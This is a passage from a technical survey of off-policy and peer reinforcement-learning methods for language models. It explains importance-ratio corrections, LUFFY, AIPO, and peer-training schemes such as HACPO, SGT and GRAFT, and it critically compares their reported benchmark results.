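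The identity holds under three conditions. The sampler must give nonzero probability to every answer the learner could give, because an answer the sampler never writes drops out of the average. The reported $\mu(y)$ must be the probability the sampler actually used, which is the honesty part of the competent-collaborator assumption. The rewards must also be correct, because otherwise the formula gives the exact gradient of the wrong objective.

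A sampler can meet these conditions even if it is nearly always wrong, as long as it sometimes writes each answer the learner might write.

### Three answers

Suppose a question has three possible answers and only the first is right. The peer strongly prefers it, and the learner doesn't.

| Answer | Peer's probability | Learner's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (right) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
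| Second | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

Averaging the ratio times the reward over the peer's answers gives $0.8 \times 0.125 \times 1 = 0.1$, which is the learner's own success rate of 10%. The peer writes the right answer eight times as often as the learner, but the ratio cuts that answer's weight to an eighth, so the peer's confidence doesn't affect the average.

A peer with reversed preferences, which gives probability 0.1 to the right answer and 0.8 to the wrong third answer, would produce the same estimate, because its ratio for the right answer is 1 and $0.1 \times 1 \times 1$ is again 0.1.

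### Dropping or capping the ratio

If the trainer drops the ratio, each answer counts in proportion to how often the peer writes it. The right answer now carries 80% of the weight instead of 10%, so the push towards it is eight times as strong. This gain depends on the peer being right. If the third answer were the right one, its weight would fall from 50% to 10%, and the push towards it would be a fifth as strong as if the learner had trained on its own answers.

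In general, dropping the ratio changes the weight on right answers to a prompt by the peer's accuracy on that prompt minus the learner's. The quality half of the competent-collaborator assumption concerns this difference, and it has to hold on each prompt. When a question has several right answers, dropping the ratio also moves the learner towards the peer's mixture of them, whereas under the exact formula every mixture of right answers scores the same.

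Capping the ratio is a milder change. *IMPALA* (2018), which describes a system for distributed reinforcement learning, replaces $\rho$ with the smaller of $\rho$ and a cap $c$ when estimating how well the learner is doing. The result is the value of a policy somewhere between the sampler and the learner, and as the cap approaches zero it becomes the value of the sampler itself. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes out the in-between policy:

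$$\pi_c(y) = \frac{\min\bigl(c\,\mu(y),\,\pi(y)\bigr)}{\sum_{y'}\min\bigl(c\,\mu(y'),\,\pi(y')\bigr)}.$$

For the three answers, the formula gives the following weights.

| Cap on the ratio | Weights on the three answers | Weight on the right answer, if it is the first | Weight on the right answer, if it is the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 20% | 40% |
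| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.125 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 80% | 10% |

With no cap, the weights are the learner's probabilities, and with a cap of 0.125 they are the peer's. Lowering the cap helps in the third column and hurts in the fourth, and the columns differ only in whether the peer's most probable answer is right. The formula divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. Skipping this step gives a smaller update with the same proportions between the answers.

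Common caps are low enough to matter. Li's guide *Rollout Correction* (2025) uses a default cap of 2 and gives typical ranges of 1.5 to 5 for single tokens and 2 to 10 for whole answers. At a cap of 2, the peer in the example doubles the right answer's weight.

### Why long answers rule out exact ratios

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. In Li's example, a ratio of 1.1 per token becomes about 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100. A trainer who throws out answers with very large ratios would therefore keep short answers and lose long ones, even if each step of reasoning were equally good. Li suggests removing the effect of length by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens, as with an answer's probability, and filtering answers by the result.

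When the text comes from another model, the ratio of the learner's probability to the sampler's is usually far too small, since a model tends to give its own writing more probability than another model would. If the sampler averages 0.9 per token on a 700-token solution and the learner averages 0.8, the ratio is $(0.8/0.9)^{700}$, or about $10^{-36}$. The formula is correct on average only because a few very rare answers have enormous ratios. No trainer samples enough answers to see one, so in practice the learner would learn nothing from the sampler.

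The effective sample size measures this noise. As a fraction of the number of sampled answers, it equals $1/E_\mu[\rho^2]$ when the weights average 1. For the three answers, $E_\mu[\rho^2]$ is 4.11, so the effective sample size is 24% of the nominal size, below the 30% at which the example code in Li's guide prints a warning. The peer with reversed preferences reaches 50%, although it is nearly always wrong, because its probabilities are closer to the learner's. The noise in an exact correction thus depends on how similar the two models are, regardless of their quality.

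Longer answers make this much worse. If each token's ratio varies around 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, regardless of the preceding tokens, $E_\mu[\rho^2]$ grows by a factor of 1.01 per token and reaches about 1,060 after 700 tokens. A thousand sampled answers would then be about as informative as one answer sampled from the learner itself.

Trainers can also apply a capped ratio to each token separately, which limits the size of the weights. This corrects for the choice of each token but not for the choice of the tokens before it, so the learner still trains on continuing text that the sampler chose. According to Li, the resulting bias can grow with the square of the answer's length and becomes intolerable when the two models differ a lot.

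Different vocabularies are also an obstacle, because a token's ratio requires its probability under both models, and one model's vocabulary may not include that token. Published collections of solutions often come without any probabilities.

Much of the experience with simplified ratios comes from an easier case, in which the sampler is the learner itself, a few updates old or running on different software. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that generation and training software can produce significantly different token probabilities from the same model weights, and that capping the ratios keeps training stable. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting every ratio to 1 while training Qwen3-4B with GRPO gave comparable final accuracy and smoother training. But the average ratio in ordinary GRPO was about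 1.0004, so there was almost nothing to correct. The result does not justify dropping the ratio for a peer whose probabilities are far from the learner's.

The same experiments showed that the ratio gives the weakest push to the tokens that most need to recover. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the ratio decides which tokens get the strongest updates. If a token in a right answer had probability 0.9 when the model wrote it and has since fallen to 0.1, its weight is only 1/9. This side effect matters more when the text comes from other models. Two recent methods for learning from such text have a more severe form of the problem, and each needed a special remedy.

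### LUFFY: one outside solution in each group

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, introduced LUFFY, which adds a solution from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, to each group of answers in GRPO. The learner writes the other seven answers in each group of eight. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions came from a published dataset. Yan and colleagues removed those longer than 8,192 tokens and those that a checker marked wrong, so the outside answer always earns a reward of 1.

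They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which makes the effect on the advantages easy to calculate. If the learner gets $k$ of its seven answers right, the outside solution's advantage is $1 - (k+1)/8 = (7-k)/8$. That is 0.875 when the learner fails every time and 0 when it always succeeds. Under ordinary GRPO, the learner would learn nothing from a group in which all its answers are wrong. Here the group also contains a correct solution to imitate, and the push to imitate it weakens as the learner improves.

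To compute the ratio for outside tokens, Yan and colleagues set the sampler's probability to 1, because they had no probabilities for the published solutions and because R1 and the learner split text into tokens differently. The weight on an outside token is then the learner's own probability for it. Yan and colleagues maintain that this keeps their theoretical guarantee, a proof that training settles at a point where the gradient vanishes. But the bound in that proof grows with the square root of the largest weight divided by the smallest. Some of the learner's token probabilities are close to zero, so the guarantee is very weak.

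In practice, the weighting also led the learner to reinforce mainly the outside tokens to which it already assigned high probability. It gave little weight to the unfamiliar ones, which were the reason for using R1. Accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off about where ordinary GRPO did, while the model's entropy collapsed.

The remedy, which Yan and colleagues call policy shaping, passes the weight through the function $f(x) = x/(x+\gamma)$ with $\gamma = 0.1$. Taking the derivative, an outside token with learner probability $\pi$ now gets the weight

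$$\frac{\gamma\,\pi}{(\pi+\gamma)^2},$$

which peaks at 0.25 when $\pi$ is 0.1. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.083 instead of 0.01. Yan and colleagues also argue that shaping makes the weights less noisy, but their calculation assumes that the ratios average 1. With a denominator of 1 no ratio can exceed 1, so this would require a learner that was already certain of every outside token.

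After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was tested on six sets of mathematics problems and, to see whether the gains carried over, on three sets of science and general reasoning questions.

| Training method | Average on mathematics | Average on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its own answers | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitating R1's solutions | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
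| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, longer training | 50.4 | 61.8 |

Compared with reinforcement learning on the same problems, LUFFY gains 4.6 points in mathematics and only 0.5 elsewhere. The published abstract reports gains of 6.4 and 6.2 points, but that comparison is less fair because it is with the best earlier models, whose developers used other training data. LUFFY's advantage over plain imitation is clearer. Imitating R1 and then continuing with reinforcement learning took more computing time and left the model more than 12 points worse outside mathematics than reinforcement learning alone.

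LUFFY helped most where the learner was weakest. On a harder set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero reward under ordinary training because it almost never succeeded, but it kept improving under LUFFY. These experiments are weak evidence about average samplers, though, since R1 is far stronger than the learner and a checker had already removed its mistakes.

### AIPO: help in the middle of an answer

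*AIPO* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner call other models for help while it is still writing an answer. It can make up to three calls per answer, choosing among a collaborator that checks a conclusion, one that supplies background knowledge and one that solves a smaller problem. In one training example, the learner had to find the probability that a lottery player who had won a prize had won the top one. It set up the fraction and called the reasoning collaborator to count the cases. The collaborator returned 90, 24 and 1, which total 115, so the learner gave the probability as 1/115.

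The finished answer mixes the learner's tokens with the collaborators'. Liu and colleagues use the ordinary GRPO ratio for the learner's tokens and set the denominator to 1 for the collaborators' tokens. They give the same reasons as Yan and colleagues and add that storing a collaborator's probabilities takes memory. They justify the step by treating each token a collaborator wrote as if the collaborator had given it a probability of 1.

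They also prove a bound on the error. Leaving aside a term for how far the learner has moved since the last update, the error is at most the largest advantage times

$$\eta = 1 - \sum_v \pi(v)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens $v$. This is small when the learner is nearly sure of the next token. But the learner is supposed to ask for help when it is unsure. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, $\eta$ is 0.58, which is hardly a small error. The proof also averages over tokens drawn from the learner's earlier version, although the tokens in question come from the collaborators. It is therefore weak support, and the case for the method rests on the experiments.

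Tokens with low probability under the learner would get almost no weight here too. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues set the weight on a collaborator's token to the learner's probability for it or 0.2, whichever is larger. The table compares the weights under each rule before they are multiplied by the advantage.

| Learner's probability for the token | Denominator of 1 | LUFFY's shaping | AIPO's floor | Ratio dropped |
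|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1 |

LUFFY gives the most weight to tokens to which the learner assigns a low but not negligible probability, and almost none to tokens with a probability near zero. AIPO's floor also covers the near-zero tokens. The floor applied to 21% of the collaborators' tokens at the start of training and to 7% by step 100, as the learner learned from the collaborators' output.

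In the three-answer example, if each answer is treated as a single token, a denominator of 1 weights each answer in proportion to the peer's probability times the learner's. The first answer then gets 47% of the weight, between the learner's 10% and the peer's 80%, and adding AIPO's floor raises its share to 64%. The third answer's share falls from the learner's 50% to 29%, and to 20% with the floor, even if it is the right one. The remedy for vanishing weights thus brings back more of the peer's preferences, whether or not the peer is right.

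Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tested it alone on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, and averaged its scores. In the LUFFY runs, the outside solutions came from the stronger model or an untrained copy of the learner instead of R1.

| Method | Outside model | Average score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 33.3 | 149 |
| LUFFY | Qwen3-30B-A3B, much stronger | 35.4 | 310 |
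| AIPO | Untrained copy of the learner | 35.4 | 166 |
| AIPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 329 |

AIPO used collaborators no stronger than the learner was at the start, and it matched the result LUFFY got with the stronger model in about half the computing time. When LUFFY used solutions from the untrained copy of the learner, its average was 32.9, slightly below plain GRPO. A checker had confirmed those solutions too, but they probably covered few problems that the learner couldn't already solve. Asking for help at the point of difficulty seems to make better use of a collaborator of equal strength.

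The knowledge collaborator, unlike the learner, had access to the reference answer while writing its background notes. However, AIPO still beat ordinary training when Liu and colleagues removed this collaborator.

Liu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, with the untrained copy as the collaborator. Without the floor, the average fell from 35.4 to 32.7. When they kept the conversations but excluded the collaborator's tokens from training, the average was 32.8. Training on those tokens with a denominator of 1 and no floor was therefore no better than ignoring them, much as LUFFY without shaping performed about the same as ordinary GRPO. In both methods, the gain depends on giving unfamiliar tokens more weight than the learner's own probability would.

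In another run, Liu and colleagues weighted the collaborators' tokens by the usual GRPO ratio, the learner's current probability divided by its previous one. This ratio stays close to 1, so the tokens were weighted almost equally. The average was 33.8, worse than with a weight that still depends partly on the learner's own probability.

### A compatible collaborator and a good one

AIPO sets the denominator to 1, so its formula contains no term for the collaborator's probabilities. The collaborator therefore need not share the learner's vocabulary or resemble it in any other way, and no difference between the two can produce an enormous weight. But Liu and colleagues argue that not every collaborator will do, because its text still has to help the learner reach right answers.

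The exact formula works with a bad sampler but becomes too noisy to use when the sampler differs too much from the learner. Replacing the denominator allows very different models to be used together, but the method then relies on the outside model being useful.

The checker limits the damage from a poor collaborator by giving no reward to answers that end up wrong. The misleading tokens in those answers can then have a negative advantage, in which case training makes them less likely. But Liu and colleagues "do not claim robustness to an adversarial collaborator", and they did not test one.

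If a collaborator inserts a false statement and the learner still reaches the right result, the false statement gets the same positive advantage as the rest of the answer, because the advantage is shared. The floor also gives its tokens a weight of at least 0.2.

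## Peer models that train on each other's checked answers

In LUFFY and AIPO, one model learns while the outside models stay fixed. In peer training, several models of different sizes or families learn together. They answer the same prompts, a checker marks every answer, and each model updates its parameters on its own answers and some of the others'. After training, each model works alone. Zhang and colleagues call this setting heterogeneous agent collaborative reinforcement learning (HACRL). They motivate it with the example of a company that solves maths problems for its users and might run a small model for quick replies and a larger one for difficult questions. If the company trains them separately, both write thousands of answers to the same problems, but each learns only from its own.

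### Problems that only one model solves

A peer is most useful on problems that it solves and the learner doesn't. Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, show how these problems limit what a pair of models can gain. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the accuracies of the weaker and the stronger model, and $p_{12}$ the share of problems that both solve. At least one of them solves a share $p_1 + p_2 - p_{12}$, so the pair's lead over its stronger member is

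$$(p_1 + p_2 - p_{12}) - p_2 = p_1 - p_{12},$$

which is the share of problems that only the weaker model solves. Two models that solve the same 70% of problems have nothing to teach each other. If they overlap on only 50%, the pair covers 90%.

A peer can solve a large share of the problems a learner fails. Jang and colleagues measured shares of 47.9% and 18.7% for SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, and these complementary successes continued throughout training. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern within one model family, where Qwen3-1.7B had a higher success rate than Qwen3-4B on 627 of 7,424 problems (8.4%).

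Some of these successes are luck, and the learner might have found a solution itself by sampling more answers. A fair test should therefore also give the model trained alone a larger sampling budget.

### Four ways to use a peer's answers

Zhang and colleagues' method is called HACPO (Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Policy Optimization), and in it every model trains on every answer to every prompt. For an answer $y$ that peer $j$ wrote, learner $k$ computes a length-normalised importance ratio,

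$$s = \frac{\pi_k(y)^{1/L_k}}{\pi_j(y)^{1/L_j}},$$

where $L_k$ and $L_j$ are the answer's lengths in each model's tokens. Differentiating HACPO's objective shows that the answer's advantage enters the update multiplied by

$$\omega\, s^{1+\alpha}, \qquad \omega = \frac{P_j}{P_k},$$

as long as $s$ lies between a floor, usually 0.8, and 1. Outside that range the answer has no effect, because the clipped ratio is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$, usually 1 or 3, makes the weight fall faster as the ratio drops. The capability ratio $\omega$ is the peer's accuracy on the current batch of prompts divided by the learner's. If the peer gets 60% right and the learner 40%, the learner multiplies the peer's answers by 1.5, and the peer multiplies the learner's by 0.67.

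HACPO also uses the capability ratio to set the baseline that it subtracts from each reward. Suppose that on one prompt the stronger model gets six of eight answers right and the weaker gets two. The plain average, 0.5, is too low a baseline for the stronger model and too high for the weaker. When training the weaker model, HACPO multiplies the stronger one's 0.75 by the capability ratio, here 0.4/0.6, which gives a baseline of $(0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375$. When training the stronger model, it multiplies the weaker one's 0.25 by the inverse ratio, which gives $(0.75 + 0.375)/2 = 0.5625$. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with exact accuracies, the expected baseline equals the learner's own expected reward, but only on average over all prompts. On a prompt that the learner never solves and the peer always solves, the baseline is 0.33 when it should be 0.

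F-TIS (Filtered Truncated Importance Sampling), by Blagoev and colleagues, multiplies each token's update by its importance ratio, capped at 2. It also sets a failed answer's advantage to zero if the learner's and the sampler's probabilities for it differ by more than a threshold. Successful answers always pass the filter. One model writes all the answers to a given prompt, so each advantage compares answers from the same model.

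Success-gated transfer, or SGT, shares much less. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, use it only when all the learner's answers to a prompt are wrong and a peer has at least one right. They then pick one of the peer's right answers, $y^*$, at random and add a term to the learner's usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - 0.1 \log \pi(y^*).$$

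Minimising this loss makes the peer's solution more probable under the learner.

GRAFT (Gated Replacement of Answer-Failed groups with peer Trajectories), by Jang and colleagues, also acts only on prompts where the learner fails every time, but it replaces the learner's eight failures with the peer's whole group of eight. The answers keep the advantages they had in the peer's group. If the peer got two of eight right, these are +1.73 for the right answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. A compatibility gate then gives each answer a weight

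$$w = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le 0.8 \\ \min(s, 1) & \text{if } s > 0.8, \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the same length-normalised ratio as in HACPO, computed with the learner's parameters before the update. GRAFT also limits how many groups pass in each direction, so that one model doesn't train on far more borrowed text than the other. It processes the borrowed groups after the learner's own.

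### A surer peer counts for less

HACPO, F-TIS and GRAFT all divide by the peer's probability. So if the learner gives two correct answers the same probability, the one whose author was more confident gets the smaller weight. The table shows this for a learner that gives a peer's answer an average token probability of 0.75. It omits HACPO's capability ratio, which is the same in every row.

| Peer's average token probability | Ratio $s$ | HACPO weight, $\alpha = 1$ | HACPO weight, $\alpha = 3$ | GRAFT weight |
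|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the peer's confidence only helps to measure compatibility. A trainer who took it as a sign of quality would want the opposite order. The checker's results measure quality, through the advantage and, in HACPO, the capability ratio. Peer training therefore doesn't need the quality half of the competent-collaborator assumption, at least where the checker is reliable, but it still needs the honesty half, since a peer that reports lower probabilities than it used gets a higher ratio.

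SGT's formula contains no peer probability. Every verified solution gets a weight of 0.1, whether the peer produced it with high confidence or by luck, and no matter how unlikely it is under the learner.

GRAFT also uses the peer's consistency, another measure of confidence. It gives priority to prompts that the peer solved more often, but excludes those it solved eight times out of eight, because a group with identical rewards has no advantages to pass on. If the peer solved a prompt seven times out of eight, each right answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65, so before the gate acts, half of the group's total push is away from the one wrong answer.

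### What uncorrected sharing does

Zhang and colleagues trained pairs of models on 7,500 MATH problems and averaged their accuracy over seven sets of mathematics problems. They compared HACPO mainly with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one length-normalised ratio for the whole answer instead of one for each token. For this baseline, they trained a model alone with sixteen answers per prompt instead of eight, which gave it as many updates as HACPO but required twice as much sampling.

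| Learner and peer | Untrained | GRPO alone | GSPO alone, double answers | Sharing without corrections | HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with its Instruct version | 63.5 | 71.7 | 69.1 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with Qwen3-4B | 78.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.8 | 46.6 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 41.2 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 60.1 |
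| Qwen3-4B-Base, with Llama3.2-3B | 41.2 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 52.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B, with Qwen3-4B-Base | 28.9 | 34.9 | 33.4 | 29.4 | 39.0 |

HACPO beat the double-answer baseline by 3.6 points on average. But doubling the answers barely helped GSPO, and HACPO's lead over plain GRPO with eight answers was 3.0 points. The average gives every set of problems equal weight, regardless of size. For Qwen3-4B, 62% of the 6.4-point gain over the double-answer baseline comes from AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which have 70 problems in total. The most reliable evidence is a repetition on MATH-500 with five random seeds. HACPO beat the same baseline by 2.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.9 for Qwen3-4B, with a standard deviation of less than one point between runs.

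Sharing without corrections did worse than training alone in every row. GSPO with the usual eight answers raised Qwen3-4B to 68.4%, while sharing without corrections left it at 58.3%, below its starting score. The checker marked the answers in that run too, so accurate marking alone doesn't make another model's text safe to train on.

Pooling the two models' answers into one group appears to be part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues removed the capability-adjusted baseline from HACPO, the 1.7B model's score fell from 49.3% to 46.5%, about what it reaches alone. Blagoev and colleagues tried F-TIS with groups drawn from both models and got clearly worse results, mostly for the larger model. A pooled version of GRAFT scored 4.0 points lower than the full method for SmolLM3-3B and 2.7 points lower for Qwen3-1.7B.

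Liu, Ram and colleagues saw the same result with their own pooled variant. It helped the stronger of two models during parts of training but held back the weaker one and lowered the average. They attribute the harm to the variance of the importance ratios. They also construct a case where naive pooling moves the learner in the wrong direction.

### Gains for the weaker model, losses for the stronger

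Blagoev and colleagues trained pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On GSM8K, F-TIS started more slowly than training alone but ended up about level with it. They then tested the models on MATH-500, a harder set they had not used in training.

The 1.5B base model rose from 40.6% to 47% when it trained with the 3B base model, while the 3B model fell from 57.5% to 54%. The 3B base model had the best score of any model trained alone, but it scored lower in all three of its pairings, at 54%, 52% and 51.3%. A 3B model specialised in programming rose from 47.8% to 59% with a smaller partner. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that it had over-fitted to code. Apart from that case, F-TIS mostly moved knowledge from the stronger model to the weaker one.

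HACPO's results look better for the stronger partners, all of which gained. But the peer has to keep improving for the method to work. When Zhang and colleagues froze Qwen3-4B-Base before any training and let only the 1.7B model learn from the shared answers, it reached 45.2%, slightly below the 46.6% it got from GRPO alone. When both models learned, the 1.7B model reached 49.3%.

SGT avoids most of the risk by leaving the learner's own training unchanged wherever it has at least one success. Liu, Ram and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B together on MATH, with five answers per prompt. With SGT, both models matched or beat plain GRPO at almost every checkpoint and reached GRPO's final accuracy earlier. The extra computation was less than 1% of that used to sample the answers. Each method was run only once, so the results are stronger evidence that SGT is safe than that it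 is much better than GRPO.

### GRAFT and its gate

Jang and colleagues compared GRAFT with GRPO, HACPO and SGT on three pairs of models with different vocabularies and training histories. Each model wrote eight answers per prompt. The scores are averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Learner | Peer | GRPO | HACPO | SGT | GRAFT | GRPO, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 31.5 | 34.9 | 37.1 | 35.7 |
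| Qwen3-1.7B | SmolLM3-3B | 31.2 | 27.2 | 31.2 | 33.4 | 32.4 |
| OctoThinker-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | 21.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | OctoThinker-3B | 31.2 | 28.4 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 32.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | OctoThinker-3B | 32.6 | 28.4 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | SmolLM3-3B | 21.2 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 23.4 |

GRAFT gained 2.1 points on average over GRPO, and 1.9 points on average across three repetitions of the training. Jang and colleagues chose the gate's threshold of 0.8 on the pair of SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, which also shows the largest gains. The average gain on the other two pairs was 1.5 points, which is a fairer estimate of the gain on a new pair. They also picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on validation problems drawn from the test sets, which inflates all the scores, though the rule was the same for every method.

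The comparison on compute is more impressive. For SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, GRAFT took 41 GPU hours to produce both models, while GRPO with 32 answers per prompt took 92 and scored 1.2 points less on average. A stronger low-compute baseline, GRPO that discards groups without a signal and samples new ones, took 51 hours and scored 2.1 points less than GRAFT for SmolLM3-3B and 0.9 less for Qwen3-1.7B. The peer doesn't have to train at the same time, either. With answers and probabilities saved from the peer's earlier solo run, GRAFT still scored 1.8 points more than GRPO on average.

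Removing the compatibility gate, so that every borrowed answer counted in full, lowered SmolLM3-3B's score by 8.4 points and Qwen3-1.7B's by 2.5, leaving both below plain GRPO. This is the clearest evidence that a peer's correct solutions can hurt the learner, because every borrowed group still contained a verified solution to a problem the learner had failed.

The gate helps partly by admitting fewer borrowed answers. To test whether its choice of answers matters too, Jang and colleagues admitted the same number at random. SmolLM3-3B lost 1.9 points and Qwen3-1.7B lost 1.1, so the choice seems to matter, but less than limiting the number admitted. These differences are uncertain because each ablation was run only once. For Qwen3-1.7B, removing only the 0.8 threshold hurt performance more than removing the whole gate, which is probably noise.

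Jang and colleagues also tried borrowing only the successful answers. SmolLM3-3B scored 7.8 points lower than with the full method, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.9 points lower. Despite the apparent contradiction, this result can be consistent with Blagoev and colleagues' finding that discarding another model's failures stabilised training, because the F-TIS filter discards only failures that are very different from what the learner would write, and GRAFT's gate discards those as well. A peer's failure in a style familiar to the learner may be a useful contrast to its success.

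Jang and colleagues' reason for processing borrowed groups last is less convincing. They argue that the learner's own updates shift its probabilities, so that clipping then restrains the later updates on borrowed tokens. But clipping affected fewer than one borrowed token in 200, so it probably doesn't explain most of the 2.5- and 1.7-point drops that occurred when the borrowed groups went first.

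### Why HACPO gained in one set of experiments and lost in another

Zhang and colleagues found gains from HACPO for every model in the table above, but in Jang and colleagues' rerun it fell below plain GRPO in five of six cases, by 4.2 points in the worst case. Both groups trained on MATH with eight answers per model and the same learning rate, so the sampling budget doesn't explain the difference.

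The baseline explains part of the difference between the original results and the rerun. Both groups trained Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on MATH-500, where plain GRPO scored 68.2% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 70.7% in the rerun. In the original, HACPO scored 69.0% with Qwen3-4B as the peer and 67.6% with Llama3.2-1B, so it beat plain GRPO by 0.8 points with one peer and trailed it by 0.6 with the other. Its advantage came from the other test sets and from the comparison with GSPO. In the rerun, HACPO scored 63.7% with SmolLM3-3B and 66.9% with OctoThinker-3B, which still put it 7.0 and 3.8 points below plain GRPO.

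The choice of models might explain the drop, since most of the original pairs came from one family, and models from the same family tend to write alike. But HACPO also showed gains when Zhang and colleagues paired models from different families, Qwen and Llama.

Tuning seems the more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues set the exponent, the floor and how fast the floor rises separately for each pair. Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.0% on MATH-500 with the exponent at 0 and 66.8% with it at 3. Jang and colleagues used the published default settings for all three pairs, after trying two variations that did worse. They had tuned GRAFT's threshold on one of the same pairs, which gave GRAFT an advantage. They also trained for three passes through the data instead of one, so the harm from an update rule slightly wrong for a pair had more time to build up.

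Jang and colleagues ruled out the explanation that HACPO fails because it shares answers on every prompt. When they applied its update only to the prompts that GRAFT selects, SmolLM3-3B scored 29.0% and Qwen3-1.7B 27.8%, both still below GRPO. The weights caused the low scores in that run. HACPO can work for a new pair of models, but it needs tuning for that pair. SGT, which uses a single small weight, loses less when the tuning is poor. Its worst result in the rerun was 0.5 points below GRPO.

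### Sharing text without probabilities

Two other methods avoid the problem of ratios between models by not using the peer's probabilities. In CORE, each model first attempts a problem twice. If any attempt succeeds, the method takes the best correct solution, removes the final answer, shortens it to at most 1,536 tokens and uses it as a hint. Each model then tries again, seeing the hint three times out of four. A model that failed before and succeeds with the hint gets a bonus on top of its reward, and smaller rewards favour solutions that differ from one another. The learner trains on the solutions it writes, not on the peer's text, so it doesn't have to imitate the peer's style.

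Mishra and colleagues trained pairs of models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on at most 1,000 problems. Phi-4-mini-reasoning reached 85.2% on MATH with a single attempt, compared with 69.7% for an earlier method that trains each model alone. The headline results are higher because they count a problem as solved if either model gets it right in either of two attempts, which assumes a perfect judge to pick the right answer. On AIME problems, a majority vote among three models scored 81.2%, compared with 78.5% for the best single model and the 82.6% a perfect judge would have reached.

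Much of CORE's apparent gain on GSM8K could come from learning the expected format. Mishra and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 55.3% before training and 92.5% after CORE, but Zhang and colleagues measured 93.6% for a model of the same name before any training. The two tests may have differed in their prompts or limits on answer length.

*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Passamani Andrade and colleagues, 2025) goes to the other extreme with SAPO (Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization), whose update depends on neither the writer's confidence nor how unfamiliar the text is. Models in an open network exchange answers as plain text, and each learner computes token probabilities for a borrowed answer as if it had written the answer itself.

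Amico and colleagues trained eight copies of a model with half a billion parameters on generated puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Each copy trained on eight questions per round, some of them with answers borrowed from the other copies. Total reward over the run was 562 with no borrowed questions, 854 with two, 1,093 with four and 946 with six, so the best setting produced 94% more reward than training alone. Some of that gain may come from selection, because the copies could skip borrowed answers with zero advantage, while the baseline had to train on everything it wrote. With six borrowed questions, scores swung up and down during training. Amico and colleagues suggest this happened because good models were learning from worse ones and too few fresh answers were entering the pool.

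The copies in this test began with identical parameters, which is the easiest case for training a model on another's text as if it were its own. In a public trial on thousands of volunteers' machines, the same half-billion-parameter model did better in the network than when trained alone after about 175 rounds, but the stronger Qwen3-0.6B did not. Blagoev and colleagues tried a similar update without ratios on their 1.5B and 3B models, and both did much worse than when trained alone.

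### Small models and exact checkers

None of these experiments trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and most used 4 billion or fewer. Small models can learn a lot from each other because each fails many problems that a similar model can solve. A pair's lead over its stronger model can't exceed that model's error rate, which suggests that strong models would benefit less on the same problems. The lead could be larger on harder problems, but these experiments don't test that.

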